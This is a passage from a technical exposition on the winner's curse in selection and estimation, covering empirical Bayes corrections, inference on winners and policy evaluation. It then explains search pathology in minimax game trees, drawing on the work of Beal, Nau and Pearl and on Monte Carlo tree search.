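This answers the objection only in part, because a learned prior still rests on assumptions. The analyst has to know the noise variance, since an observed variance of 2 could also come from true values with a variance of 2 and no noise. If the evaluator overrates every option by the same amount, the learned mean is too high by that amount. The shape of the prior can also be wrong. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019), in *Inference on Winners*, simulated the selection of American neighborhoods with high economic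 mobility, using data from the 50 largest commuting zones. Conventional estimates for the selected neighborhoods were badly biased in many zones. An empirical Bayes correction with a normal prior reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it, because the true values weren't normally distributed.

Most such corrections also assume that an option's noise level is unrelated to its true value. *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (2022) warns that they can perform poorly when this is false, and proposes a prior whose mean and spread depend on the noise level. Suppose that options as noisy as A are worth 2 on average instead of 0. A's estimate of 3 then shrinks only to 2.2, and A is the better choice. The raw estimates already rank A above B, and shrinking both toward 0 would wrongly reverse that ranking.

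Mudd and colleagues try to protect their method against a wrong prior by adjusting the shrinkage to each experiment. They learn τ² from past experiments, set the prior mean to 0, and replace τ² with (V² + τ²)/4. An estimate far from zero therefore gets a much wider prior and hardly shrinks. In their simulations and in tests on Meta's data, the method reduced bias more than existing methods did, even when they deliberately violated some of the assumptions.

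Whether to trust an extreme estimate depends on where it comes from. At Meta, an extreme result may well be a real success that ordinary shrinkage would hide, but in a search with a faulty evaluator, an extreme score is more likely to be an error. The defective candidates described earlier are worth −1 but receive 10 extra points, so they score 9 on average. Ordinary shrinkage with w = 0.5 reduces that score to 4.5, which is still high enough to beat the sound candidates in most searches. The adjusted method reduces it only to about 8.6.

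### A fresh estimate of the winner

An analyst can do without a prior by estimating the winner again. Suppose that every option has two unbiased estimates with independent errors, Vᴬ for choosing and Vᴮ for forecasting. Let k be the option with the highest Vᴬ. The choice of k doesn't depend on the errors in Vᴮ, so k's second estimate is still unbiased, and E[Vᴮₖ − μₖ] = 0. This holds for any number of options and any distribution of true values. Double Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, separates choosing from valuing in the same way.

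Machine-learning researchers do the same when they choose among models with one part of their data and measure the winner's accuracy on the rest. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* observes that many are tempted to let the second part influence the choice too, which brings the bias back.

Splitting a fixed amount of data makes the choice worse. If the noise variance of 1 in the search over 100 candidates comes from using all the data, half the data gives a noise variance of 2, and a winner chosen on that half is worth 1.45 on average instead of 1.77. Where possible, it's better to choose with all the data and then collect new data on the winner alone, which takes only one additional evaluation in a search over a thousand hypotheses.

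The errors do have to be independent, however. Asking the same network twice may not be enough, because it can repeat a systematic mistake.

### Inference on winners

If there's no new data, it's still possible to correct the winner's estimate using how close the runner-up came. Andrews and colleagues begin with the fact that the winner's estimate must exceed every other estimate. Given the runner-up's estimate x, the winner's estimate therefore follows a normal distribution with everything below x cut off, provided the errors are independent. Their corrected estimate is the true value μ for which the observed result would be exactly the median of this truncated distribution. With a noise of 1, it solves

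1 − Φ(V − μ) = ½ × (1 − Φ(x − μ))

where V is the winner's estimate and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. The corrected estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, whatever the true values are. No prior appears in the equation.

Solving it for a winner with an estimate of 3 gives the following results.

| Runner-up's estimate | Corrected estimate of the winner |
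|---|---|
| 0.0 | 3.00 |
| 2.0 | 2.69 |
| 2.5 | 1.93 |
| 2.9 | −3.84 |

A clear winner needs no correction, which is an advantage over methods that shrink every estimate. But in a near tie, the corrected estimate can be implausibly low, far below any of the evaluator's scores. Long searches often produce near ties, so this is a serious weakness for a search over many hypotheses.

The same calculation yields confidence intervals. Conventional intervals become misleading as the number of options grows. If all options are equally good, a standard 95% interval around the winner's estimate contains its true value 95% of the time with two options, 78% with ten and 28% with fifty. An alternative, which the paper calls projection, widens the interval enough to cover all the options at once. For 100 independent estimates, it extends 3.47 standard deviations to each side instead of 1.96, even when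 the winner is so far ahead that the conventional interval would have been adequate. Andrews and colleagues also propose a hybrid of projection and the first method, which stays close to the conventional result for clear winners and limits how wide the interval can become in near ties.

"Inference on Winners" applies its methods to an experiment on charitable giving, in which a donor offered to match other people's gifts on various terms. The corrected estimates for the most successful offer were below the lower end of the conventional confidence interval. The methods take the choice of winner as given, so they improve only the forecast of how well the winner will do.

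### When the model is wrong

Both a fresh estimate and inference on winners require estimates that are unbiased before selection. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* shows how much can go wrong when they aren't, with a simple example in which an accurate model recommends a useless treatment.

A treatment has a dose t between 0 and 1. Its benefit rises linearly from 0 at t = 0 to a maximum of y at t = t₀, then falls linearly to 0 at t = 1. An analyst with unlimited data on randomly assigned doses fits a straight line through the origin. The best-fitting line has a slope of (1 + t₀)y/2. The line always rises, so the analyst picks the largest dose, t = 1, where the predicted benefit is (1 + t₀)y/2 but the true benefit is 0.

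With y = 100 and t₀ = 0.99, the predicted benefit of the chosen dose is 99.5, although the line's root mean square error over all doses is only 5.8. As t₀ approaches 1, this error approaches zero and the predicted benefit approaches 100. Sample splitting doesn't help because a second unlimited sample gives exactly the same line. Since y can be any number, the winner's curse can be arbitrarily large.

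The paper counts this model as calibrated because it is very accurate on average. A calibration check confined to the highest predictions might find the problem, but only if it were very narrow. Among the top tenth of doses, the average prediction is 94.5 and the average benefit is 90.9, which looks acceptable. Among the top hundredth, the averages are 99 and 50.

A model of the right form can fail in a similar way if the fitting method shrinks its coefficients. Suppose an agency sends people to one of two locations, and a person's outcome is b times some characteristic x at either one. The analyst's model allows the effect of x to differ between the locations. Almost everyone in the records went to the second location, so the analyst can estimate the total effect of x there but not how much of it is specific to that location. Ridge regression, a standard method that penalizes large coefficients,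 splits the effect evenly between a general effect and one specific to the second location. The model then predicts that people with a negative x would do better at the first location. Sending them there has a predicted average benefit of about 0.2b, but the true benefit is zero.

Ridge regression gives the posterior mean under a normal prior centered on zero for each coefficient, so this is again shrinkage with a prior that doesn't fit the facts. Shrinking the parts of a model can therefore inflate the score of the option it recommends. Enough data from the first location would correct the mistake, but until then repeated samples give nearly the same wrong answer.

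The paper also simulates a larger case, modeled on programs that use predictions to decide where refugees should live. The simulated refugees could go to 43 locations, and by design no assignment could raise the overall employment rate. After training on 33,000 cases, standard methods produced estimated gains of around 60%. Published studies of real programs had reported gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation doesn't prove those gains false, and one research team has since supported its reported gains with a method that doesn't rely on predicted outcomes. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that chose a policy from data and reported its benefit, 53 used a model's predictions to estimate the benefit, and 35 of those used the same model that had chosen the policy.

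### Planning for the later check

A safer way to evaluate a policy is inverse probability weighting, which uses real outcomes from people who happened to receive the treatment the policy would have given them, with more weight on those whose treatment was unlikely. The estimate is unbiased if the original assignment probabilities are known and the policy was chosen on separate data. With many possible treatments, however, few people will have received the recommended one, so the estimate can be too noisy to be useful.

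*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) presents a method that accounts for this problem when choosing the policy. It looks for policies with both a large predicted benefit and a large ratio of that benefit to the standard error of the later evaluation. These goals conflict, and the user selects a compromise. Most of the policies assign treatments partly at random. Where outcomes are very uncertain, these policies stay close to the original assignment probabilities, so more of the recorded outcomes remain usable.

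Bastani and colleagues tested this on data from an experiment in which about 680,000 pharmacy patients received either one of 22 text messages encouraging flu vaccination or no message. Sending each patient the message with the best predicted effect was predicted to raise the vaccination rate by 20%. On separate test data, the measured increase was 3.5% and not statistically significant. A policy from the new method also raised the rate by about 3.5%, but its standard error was small enough for the increase to be significant at the 95% level. A more cautious policy produced about half that increase, significant at the 99% level.

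The model's predictions for the new policies were still far too optimistic, so the method doesn't correct the score. It also didn't find a more effective policy in this case. Its advantage was that the test data could confirm the benefit.

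## How deeper game-tree search can make moves worse

The searches described so far scored each option directly and kept the one with the best score. A chess or checkers program usually looks several moves ahead instead, scores the positions it reaches, and works backward from those scores to choose a move. Working backward means taking the maximum or minimum of noisy estimates many times. Around 1980, two researchers showed that this can make the final choice worse as the program looks further ahead.

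### Minimax and depth-limited search

A game tree contains every way a game could continue from the current position. Each node is a position, the root is the current one, and the branches below a node are the moves available there. The number of moves at each node is the branching factor. The games in this section have two players who take turns, no chance and no hidden information. One player, Max, wants the final value to be high, and the other, Min, wants it to be low.

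With unlimited time, a program could follow every line of play to its end and work backward to value each position. A position's value is the highest value among the positions Max can move to if it is Max's turn, or the lowest among those Min can move to if it is Min's. This procedure, called minimax, would take far too long for chess. Beal (1999), in *The Nature of Minimax Search*, cites an estimate that valuing the starting position would take a computer 100 centuries, even under extremely favorable assumptions.

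In 1948, the mathematician Norbert Wiener suggested a practical substitute, which is to stop after a few moves, estimate the value of each position reached, and treat those estimates as if they were exact. If e(g) is the evaluator's estimate for position g, the value of g after looking d moves ahead is

- v₀(g) = e(g)
- v_d(g) = the highest v_{d−1}(g′) among the next positions g′, if Max is to move
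- v_d(g) = the lowest v_{d−1}(g′) among the next positions g′, if Min is to move

Programmers call v_d(g) a backed-up value. A search to depth d picks the move that leads to the position with the best v_{d−1}, breaking ties at random.

In *Minimaxing Theory and Practice* (1988), Kaindl gives a small example with two moves at each turn and a search to depth 3. The evaluator scores the eight frontier positions, from left to right, as 3, −2, 4, 9, −2, −1, 4 and −5. Max moves last and takes the higher score in each pair, which gives 3, 9, −1 and 4. Min moves before that and takes the lower of each two, which leaves 3 on the left and −1 on the right, so Max moves left. The highest frontier score, 9, has no effect on this choice because Min would choose the branch worth 3 instead.

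Nearly everyone assumed that a deeper search of this kind gives better moves, and experience with game programs supported that assumption. Kaindl describes a tournament between versions of the chess program Belle that used the same evaluator but searched to different depths. The version that looked eight half-moves ahead beat the one that looked seven ahead by 16½ points to 3½.

### How errors grow on the way up

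Donald Beal, a computer scientist in London who had written a chess program, wanted to calculate how much more reliable a backed-up value is than the evaluator's direct estimate, but in a simple model he found that the backed-up value is less reliable. Dana Nau, then a doctoral student at Duke University, reached a similar result while studying the quality of the chosen move. According to Zuckerman and colleagues, the two made the discovery independently.

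A tree with two moves at each turn is enough to show the effect. Suppose an evaluator labels each frontier position as a win or a loss for Max. Each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, whether the position is a win or a loss, and the errors are independent. Suppose also that Max can force a win from each frontier position with probability 0.618, independently of the others. Min moves one level above the frontier, so a position there is a win for Max only if both of the next positions are wins, which has probability 0.618², or about 0.382.

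| True values of the two next positions | Probability | The backed-up value is wrong if | Chance of this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wins | 0.382 | at least one looks like a loss | 0.19 |
| One win, one loss | 0.472 | both look like wins | 0.09 |
| Both losses | 0.146 | both look like wins | 0.01 |

Multiplying each probability by the corresponding chance of an error and adding the results gives 0.117, so the error rate has risen from 10% to about 11.7%. The errors are also now more common for true wins, where the backed-up value is wrong 19% of the time, than for true losses, where it is wrong only 7.1% of the time. This is because the lower of two noisy estimates tends to be too low, for the same reason that the highest of several tends to be too high.

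Max moves at the next level up, where a position is a loss only if both positions that follow it are losses. This again has a probability of 0.382. The backed-up value is then wrong if either one looks like a win, which has a chance of 1 − 0.929², or 0.137. With one win and one loss, the value is wrong if both look like losses, a chance of 0.19 × 0.929, or 0.176. With two wins, the chance is 0.19², or 0.036. The total error rate is now about 14.1%. Taking the maximum has removed most of the lopsidedness in the errors but hasn't recovered the lost information. Max can win 61.8% of the positions at this level, as at the frontier, so the same two steps can repeat all the way up the tree.

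Beal's analysis covers any branching factor b. Let λ be the share of positions that are lost for the player whose turn it is. A position is lost when every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, so λ stays the same from level to level if

(1 − λ)ᵇ = λ

With two moves, λ is 0.382. Suppose the evaluator has a small error rate p. If all b next positions are won for the opponent, which has a probability of λ, an error in any of them changes the backed-up value, and the chance of this is about bp. If exactly one of them is lost for the opponent, which has a probability of bλ(1 − λ)ᵇ⁻¹, only an error in that one matters, and its chance is p. If more than one is lost for the opponent, it takes at least two errors to change the value, and Beal ignores this case because errors are rare. Adding the first two cases and simplifying gives the error rate one level up:

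p′ ≈ p × bλ / (1 − λ)

| Branching factor b | Growth in the error rate per level |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 1.62 |
| 10 | 1.97 |
| 20 | 2.37 |
| 40 | 2.82 |

In the example, the error rate grows by a factor smaller than 1.24 because the formula assumes very rare errors, and 10% is not very rare. A typical chess position offers a few dozen moves, so under the model the error rate in chess would more than double with each level. But chess programs were clearly improving with depth, and Beal called his result "disappointing". He offered six possible explanations, including that error in the value may be the wrong measure, since a player needs to choose a move rather than judge the position.

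In the two-move example, however, the choice also gets worse. Suppose Max has one winning move and one losing move. If a fraction x of wins look like losses and a fraction y of losses look like wins, Max picks the winning move with probability 1 − (x + y)/2, counting ties as half. Repeating the two steps gives the following figures.

| Levels backed up | Wrong values | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
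| 0 | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 11.7% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 86.0% |
| 4 | 19.3% | 81.0% |
| 6 | 25.4% | 75.2% |
| 8 | 32.2% | 69.2% |
| 10 | 39.3% | 63.4% |

After ten levels, 39.3% of the backed-up values are wrong, while always guessing the more common result would be wrong only 38.2% of the time. The backed-up values still help a little in choosing a move, but far less than the evaluator's direct estimates would.

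### Nau's theorem

Nau proved that in a large family of game trees, searching deeper keeps making the choice of move worse until it is no better than random. The proof is in his dissertation, *Quality of Decision Versus Depth of Search on Game Trees* (Nau, 1979), and *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) summarizes it.

Each tree in the family, called G(m,n), is infinite and has m + n moves at every turn. If the player to move can force a win, m of the moves keep the win and the other n lose it. If the player can't force a win, every move loses. The choice of move therefore matters only in winning positions, where a random move is correct with probability m/(m + n).

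The evaluator returns a whole number from 0 to r. Its errors are independent, and its scores for losses are a mirror image of its scores for wins. For example, an evaluator with four possible scores might give a win for Max a 3 with probability 0.4, a 2 with probability 0.3, a 1 with probability 0.2 and a 0 with probability 0.1. A loss would get the same scores with the probabilities reversed. If D(d) is the probability that a search to depth d picks a correct move, the theorem states that

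D(d) → m/(m + n) as d → ∞

This holds for almost every evaluator of this kind and for all but finitely many pairs of m and n. "Almost every" here means that an evaluator drawn at random from all possible ones has zero probability of being an exception. A perfect evaluator is one of the exceptions.

The simplest tree in the family is G(1,1), with one right and one wrong move at each real decision. Nau proved that the theorem covers every imperfect evaluator on this tree. He also calculated the rate of decline. The middle column below is for the four-score evaluator just described, and the last column is for a very accurate one with five possible scores.

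| Search depth | Correct moves, four-score evaluator | Correct moves, accurate evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.996 |
| 3 | 0.639 | 0.990 |
| 5 | 0.560 | 0.972 |
| 7 | 0.522 | 0.927 |
| 9 | 0.507 | 0.839 |
| 11 | 0.502 | 0.711 |
| 13 | 0.500 | 0.583 |
| 15 | 0.500 | 0.515 |

A more accurate evaluator delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. If an evaluator is wrong more often than right, its accuracy rises toward 50% as the search deepens. When Nau reversed the four-score evaluator so that it tended to favor losses, it was right 25% of the time at depth 1 and 50% at depth 11.

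The choice becomes random because the moves very often end up with the same backed-up value, and even when the values differ, the difference is almost no guide to which move wins. With the four-score evaluator, a search to depth 9 gives the winning move a value of 2 with probability 0.73 and the losing move the same value with probability 0.72. At depth 10, both moves have a value of 1 with probability 0.92.

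Both moves tend to look good at odd search depths and bad at even ones, a pattern Nau called "manic-depressive". He traced it to the advantage of moving last. In a tree with b moves at each turn and final positions that are wins or losses at random, suppose the share of wins for the player who moves last is above λ, the constant from Beal's analysis. That player's chance of having a forced win then approaches 100% as the tree gets deeper. With eight moves per turn and equal shares of wins and losses, the chance is already above 99.99% at depth 3. In an odd-depth search, the player doing the searching makes the last move, so the position looks good regardless of its true value. This explanation is informal because the scores at the frontier of G(m,n) aren't fully independent, but it matches Nau's calculations.

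The dissertation also shows that the decline is guaranteed whenever λ for a tree with m + n moves is smaller than both the probability that a true win gets the evaluator's lowest score and the probability that it gets the highest. This version of the condition assumes that wins and losses can get the same range of scores. For the four-score evaluator, the smaller of the two probabilities is 0.1. Since λ is 0.103 with 21 moves and 0.0996 with 22, every G(m,n) with 22 or more moves per turn is pathological for this evaluator. With fewer moves, the decline may or may not occur, and in some trees deeper search makes a correct move nearly certain.

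Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, extended the result to trees without the regular pattern of right and wrong moves, and to errors that may depend on each other or vary in distribution. The result requires only that each position gets the highest possible score with a probability of at least c, and that knowing the scores of other positions at the same depth never lowers this probability by more than a factor of ρ. If c/ρ is larger than λ, the probability that all the moves tie approaches 1 as the search gets deeper. Because λ shrinks toward zero as the branching factor grows, any evaluator that meets these requirements will fail in this way if the branching factor is large enough.

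### Pearl's game

These results no longer apply once the search reaches the end of the game, where the true values are available. They also rest on a simplified model of evaluator error. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, therefore studied a game that people could play, with an evaluator that a sensible programmer might write. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had invented the game to study the efficiency of search methods, not pathology.

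The game starts with a board whose squares each contain a 1 or a 0 at random. One player cuts the board in half vertically and throws one half away. The other player cuts what remains in half horizontally and throws one half away. They take turns until one square is left. The player who moved last, whom Nau called Max, wins if that square contains a 1, and the opponent wins otherwise. Each square contains a 1 with probability 0.382, which is the value of λ when each position has two moves. With any other probability, the same player would win almost every long game.

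The evaluator counts the 1s on the remaining board. This is a reasonable guide because a board with more 1s is more likely to be a win for Max. Nau calculated the exact probability that a minimax search picks the right half in positions where one half wins and the other loses. To do this, he counted the winning arrangements for each board size and number of 1s. The last column of the table gives his results for positions 15 moves from the end. The third column gives the evaluator's accuracy on boards at the search frontier, measured by how often it would pick the winning board if it compared a win and a loss directly.

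| Search depth | Moves left at the frontier | Correct in a direct comparison there | Correct 15 moves from the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0.588 | 0.588 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.652 | 0.563 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.765 | 0.546 |
| 11 | 4 | 0.849 | 0.540 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.902 | 0.555 |
| 13 | 2 | 0.947 | 0.501 |
| 14 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Some of Nau's readers had suggested that chess programs avoid pathology because their evaluators become more accurate toward the end of the game, so that a deeper search uses better information. Experts on game programs told Nau that this wasn't so, and chess evaluators were notoriously poor in the endgame. In Pearl's game the evaluator does get much better as the search deepens to depth 13, but the decisions get worse over the same range, apart from a small rise at depths 11 and 12 from 0.538 at depth 10.

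The contrast is greatest at depth 13, where two moves remain and the board has four squares. Min throws away one half and Max then picks one of the two remaining squares, so Max wins if each half contains at least one 1. Three or four 1s always mean a win, and one or none always means a loss. Only a count of two leaves any doubt, because Max wins if the 1s are in different halves and loses if they are in the same half. A direct comparison of a won position with a lost one ties at 2 only about 10.5% of the time.

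Backing the counts up through twelve levels makes that tie almost universal. About 49% of four-square boards have at least two 1s, which is above the 38.2% threshold, so the share of positions with a backed-up value of at least 2 rises toward 100%. Only about 16% have three or more, which is below the threshold, so the share with a backed-up value of at least 3 falls toward zero. By the time the values reach the two moves being compared, the winning move almost always has a value of 2, and the losing move also does in about 99.8% of cases. The search therefore has to guess nearly every time, and it is right only 50.1% of the time.

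The problem disappears one level deeper. With a single move left, the board has two squares, and Max wins if either contains a 1. A count of 0 is a loss and any other count is a win, so the evaluator makes no mistakes that matter, and minimax returns the correct result at the root. A program should therefore search 14 moves ahead if it can, but if it can manage only 13, it would do better to search just one.

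Nau checked his calculations by generating 3,200 random games for each starting distance from 3 to 14 moves, and the simulated probabilities differed from the calculated ones by no more than 4%. He couldn't go beyond 15 moves because the computer crashed after about 48 hours of processor time on the calculation for 16. He expected the pattern to continue in longer games but had no proof.

In short games with two-way cuts, deeper search generally helps. Seven moves from the end, the probability of a correct decision rises from 0.765 at depth 1 to 0.806 at depth 5. Nau (1983) simulated the same game with more ways to cut the board. With five pieces to choose from at each move, the probability of a correct decision seven moves from the end falls from 0.594 at depth 1 to 0.538 at depth 5.

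Pathology also depends on how the board is filled. In the 1982 paper, Nau kept the same moves and evaluator but arranged the 1s and 0s so that closely related positions had similar strength. Deeper search then improved the decisions.

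## What decides whether deeper search helps or harms

Chess programs play better when they search deeper. Nau noted in 1982 that the most successful ones searched as deeply as they could, even if that meant using a faster, less accurate evaluator. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) count hardware that allowed deeper search among the main reasons for the success of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Yet in the models that Beal and Nau studied, deeper search does harm. Chess must have some property that those models lack, and researchers have proposed several.

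### Similar strength in nearby positions

A chess move usually changes only a small part of the position, so a strong position tends to lead to other strong positions. In Pearl's game, the two halves of a board have unrelated strengths. Nau suspected that this difference affects whether deeper search helps or harms. Later researchers used the term local similarity for the degree to which nearby nodes of a search tree have similar true values.

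In his 1982 test, Nau made related positions similar by randomly giving every move in the game tree a value of +1 or −1. He added up the values along the path to each final square and put a 1 in the square if the sum was positive and a 0 otherwise, so squares that share most of their path tend to contain the same number. He called this an incremental game. The table gives the probability of a correct decision 14 moves from the end.

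| Search depth | Pearl's game | Incremental game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.601 | 0.877 |
| 3 | 0.586 | 0.918 |
| 5 | 0.575 | 0.936 |
| 7 | 0.567 | 0.954 |
| 9 | 0.556 | 0.966 |
| 11 | 0.552 | 0.979 |
| 12 | 0.501 | 0.981 |

The figures for the incremental game come from 3,200 simulated games. Nau found no pathology at any length from 3 to 14 moves. In 1983 he published better estimates for games of up to 13 moves, which show the same pattern. With 13 moves left, accuracy rises from 0.910 at depth 1 to 0.986 at depth 11.

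The earlier example with two moves per turn and a 10% error rate shows why similarity helps. Suppose one of Max's moves leads only to won positions and the other only to lost ones. On the winning side, a position where Min is to move looks lost if either of the next two positions looks lost, which happens 19% of the time. One level up, where Max is to move, a position looks lost only if both of the next two do, which happens 3.6% of the time (0.19²). On the losing side, the chance of an error is 1% after one level and 2% after two. Max therefore picks the right move 97.2% of the time after two levels and 99.7% after four, compared with 86.0% and 81.0% when positions were independent. Taking the minimum still makes some errors more common, but taking the maximum then removes most of them, because Max has a second winning position to fall back on.

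The rules of a game can also create similarity. In one game that Nau studied, the players take turns removing a number from either end of a row. Removing the left number and then the right one gives the same row as removing them in the other order, so a player's two moves lead to many of the same positions. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, report that a normally pathological class of games stopped being pathological when several paths could lead to the same position.

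### Wins and losses before the last move

Pearl agreed that strong similarity could prevent pathology but doubted that chess has enough of it. Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko report in *Search versus Knowledge* that he pointed out that a player who tries hard enough can abruptly ruin almost any chess position. He also calculated that, in a class of games without such similarity, deeper search helps only if the evaluator's error falls by more than half with each extra level. In Pearl's game, the evaluator's error in a direct comparison falls from 41% at depth 1 to 5% at depth 13, an average reduction of only about 16% per level.

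Pearl's explanation was that chess is full of traps, which are moves that end the game early. A program can score these endings exactly, and a deeper search finds more of them. When Pearl added final positions at random throughout his trees, the pathology disappeared.

Abramson tested this idea in Pearl's game in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (2013, first presented in 1985). The game always runs to the last move, but some boards are decided earlier. The player who cuts horizontally and moves last can force a win on any board with a complete row of 1s by keeping that row at every turn. A diagonal of 1s on a square board also lets this player force a win. The opponent can force a win with a complete column of 0s. Abramson's new evaluator gave these boards the highest or lowest possible score and scored all others by counting their 1s.

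He then ran 100 random games for each setting, in which one player saw only the next move and the other looked further ahead. The new evaluator wasn't pathological in any of the cases where the plain count was. It also helped in a 12-move game where the plain count wasn't pathological. The last player, when able to see as far as the tenth move, won 66 of 100 games with the plain count and 90 with the new evaluator. Some of this gain may come from the diagonal rule, which favors the last player, rather than from looking ahead. With only 100 games per setting, a win rate near 50% also has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

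### Realistic errors and finer scores

Beal's model has only two true values, win and loss, and the evaluator's error rate is the same at every depth. Luštrek's *Pathology in heuristic search* replaces the two values with real numbers and adds normally distributed noise to them. The amount of noise is still the same at every depth, but deeper search improves the result, even without similarity between neighboring positions.

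His explanation is that when a game is evenly balanced, positions close to the current one are also nearly balanced, while many positions further down the tree are clearly won or lost. The same noise is much less likely to make a clear win look like a loss than a narrow one. Suppose that positive values are wins and that the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A position worth 0.5 looks like a loss 31% of the time, but a position worth 3 only 0.1% of the time. A deeper search therefore confuses wins with losses less often, even though the evaluator is no more precise. Luštrek, Gams and Bratko (2005), in *Why Minimax Works*, conclude that this alone is enough to eliminate the pathology.

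To benefit from deeper search, an evaluator needs enough granularity, which is the number of distinct values it can return. Early studies disagreed about whether granularity matters. According to Zuckerman and colleagues, Bratko and Gams, and also Pearl, found that evaluators with more values didn't prevent pathology. In later simulations by Scheucher and Kaindl, errors fell sharply with depth when the evaluator had many values. However, their trees also gave related positions similar values, so granularity wasn't the only difference from the earlier models.

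Luštrek explains that a coarse evaluator causes trouble because minimax narrows the range of scores. At each level, minimax keeps one score from each set of moves, and the very high and very low scores disappear first. Suppose an evaluator gives positions independent scores from ten equally common values, and there are two moves per turn. After twelve levels of minimax, 61% of positions have the fourth-lowest score and 38% have the fifth-lowest. With five moves per turn, 98% of positions have the third-lowest score after only six levels. Most comparisons between moves are then ties. Finer scores would leave some differences within this narrow range.

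*Error Minimizing Minimax* (Wilson, Parker and Nau, 2009) summarizes work by Luštrek, Gams and Bratko on how many distinct scores an evaluator needs to avoid pathology. If neighboring positions are independent, the number grows exponentially with the branching factor. If they are similar, a fairly small number is enough. Most chess programs use thousands.

### A bias that all the moves share

Sadikov and colleagues studied a real chess endgame, with White's king and rook against Black's lone king. They used a database of 28,056 positions that gives the exact number of moves to checkmate in each won position. They added normally distributed noise to these numbers, with standard deviations from 0.25 to 20 moves, and backed up the results through up to 32 half-moves.

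This endgame has similar neighboring positions and plenty of opportunities for blunders, but deeper search didn't reliably make the backed-up values more accurate. The typical error stayed about the same for some evaluators and grew for others. Yet for all the evaluators with an initial error below 3 moves, White's play improved as the search got deeper, until it leveled off. With much noisier evaluators, White couldn't deliver checkmate within the 50 moves allowed.

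Deeper search could make the values less accurate and still improve play because most of the growing error was a bias shared by all the positions, which leaves the ranking of the moves unchanged. White wants to checkmate in as few moves as possible, so at the bottom of the tree the program takes the lowest of several noisy estimates. That estimate tends to be too low, which is the optimizer's curse. One level up, Black takes the highest estimate, but nearly all the estimates available are already too low. When Sadikov and colleagues subtracted the average bias, the remaining error fell sharply with depth, although for the noisiest evaluators it later rose again.

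Minimax can reduce the spread of evaluation errors while adding bias. Suppose two positions have the same true value, and their estimates have independent, normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The higher of the two estimates is 0.56 too high on average, but its standard deviation is only 0.83. The root mean square error, which combines bias and spread, is still 1. If every move has the same bias, the smaller spread makes it easier to tell good moves from bad ones.

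Beal measured errors in values, so a shared bias could make minimax look worse in his analysis than it is in play. Such a bias can't explain Nau's results, because Nau counted wrong choices.

### How the factors combine

In *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), Nau, Luštrek and colleagues studied several of these factors together in artificial game trees. Pathology was more likely and more severe when the branching factor was high and local similarity and granularity were low. They treated the effects of multiple paths and of reliably scored positions as special cases of local similarity.

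Gams (2008), in *Patologija koncno razlozena*, reports that similarity and granularity both strongly reduce pathology in models of this kind. A higher branching factor makes pathology only slightly more common, but it amplifies the effect of deeper search, whether harmful or helpful. For example, in Nau's figures for incremental games seven moves from the end, going from depth 1 to depth 5 reduces wrong decisions from 7.6% to 1.5% with two moves per turn, and from 3.1% to 0.2% with five. In Pearl's game, the same increase in the branching factor makes deeper search harmful.

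Nau and colleagues also found pathology in real games. They measured it by dividing the accuracy of a search by the accuracy of a search one level deeper, so a result above 1 means the extra level did harm. In two chess endgames, deeper search helped overall but did harm in 5.5% to 9.2% of positions. In the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle for one player, it did harm in 19.7% of positions. Kalah, a game in which players move seeds around a board of pits, was the first real game to show pathology throughout, if there were enough moves per turn. The researchers had simplified its rules, for example by ending the game after a fixed number of moves.

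Wilson and colleagues explain why small areas of pathology should exist in almost any game. They assume two moves per turn and independent evaluator errors. As in the earlier example with a 10% error rate, looking one move ahead makes a value less reliable only if every move loses. Any game that both players can win must contain such positions.

However, this argument concerns values, and a player whose moves all lose can't choose a wrong one, so the larger error matters only if it changes a decision higher in the tree. The search may have reduced the error before it reaches that decision.

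### Monte Carlo tree search

Many modern programs don't use minimax. AlphaGo and other Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree one position at a time and backs up averages. When Zuckerman and colleagues wrote their 2018 paper, they knew of no research on pathology in this method. Its most common version, called UCT, repeats three steps:

1. The program moves down the tree from the root. At each position s, it goes to the next position s′ with the highest value of Q(s′) + c × √(ln n(s) / n(s′)). Here Q(s′) is the average score of s′ so far, from the point of view of the player to move, and n is the number of visits to a position.
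2. When the program reaches a new position, it adds it to the tree and estimates its value, either with an evaluator or by playing random moves to the end of the game.
3. It includes this score in the average of every position along the path.

After a set number of iterations, the program plays the move with the highest average. The second term of the formula favors positions with few visits, and the constant c controls how strongly. A small c concentrates visits on moves that have done well so far, while a larger one spreads them more evenly. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved in 2006 that UCT finds the best move in the limit, but their proof doesn't guarantee that the choice improves steadily as iterations increase.

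Nguyen and Ramanujan tested UCT on artificial games that they call critical win-loss games. If the player to move is losing, every move loses. If the player is winning, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with probability γ, the critical rate. A winning player therefore can't go wrong when γ is 0 and has only one right move when γ is 1. With two moves per turn, a rate of 1 gives the same tree as Nau's G(1,1). A program can generate the tree as it searches, so the games can be very large.

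High critical rates are common in chess. Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled positions and used deep searches by the chess program Stockfish to judge which moves lost a won game. In about 40% to 50% of the positions, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move were such moves. To make their artificial evaluator realistic, they scored each won position in the artificial game with a random draw from Stockfish's immediate evaluations of won chess positions, and each lost position with a draw from its evaluations of lost ones.

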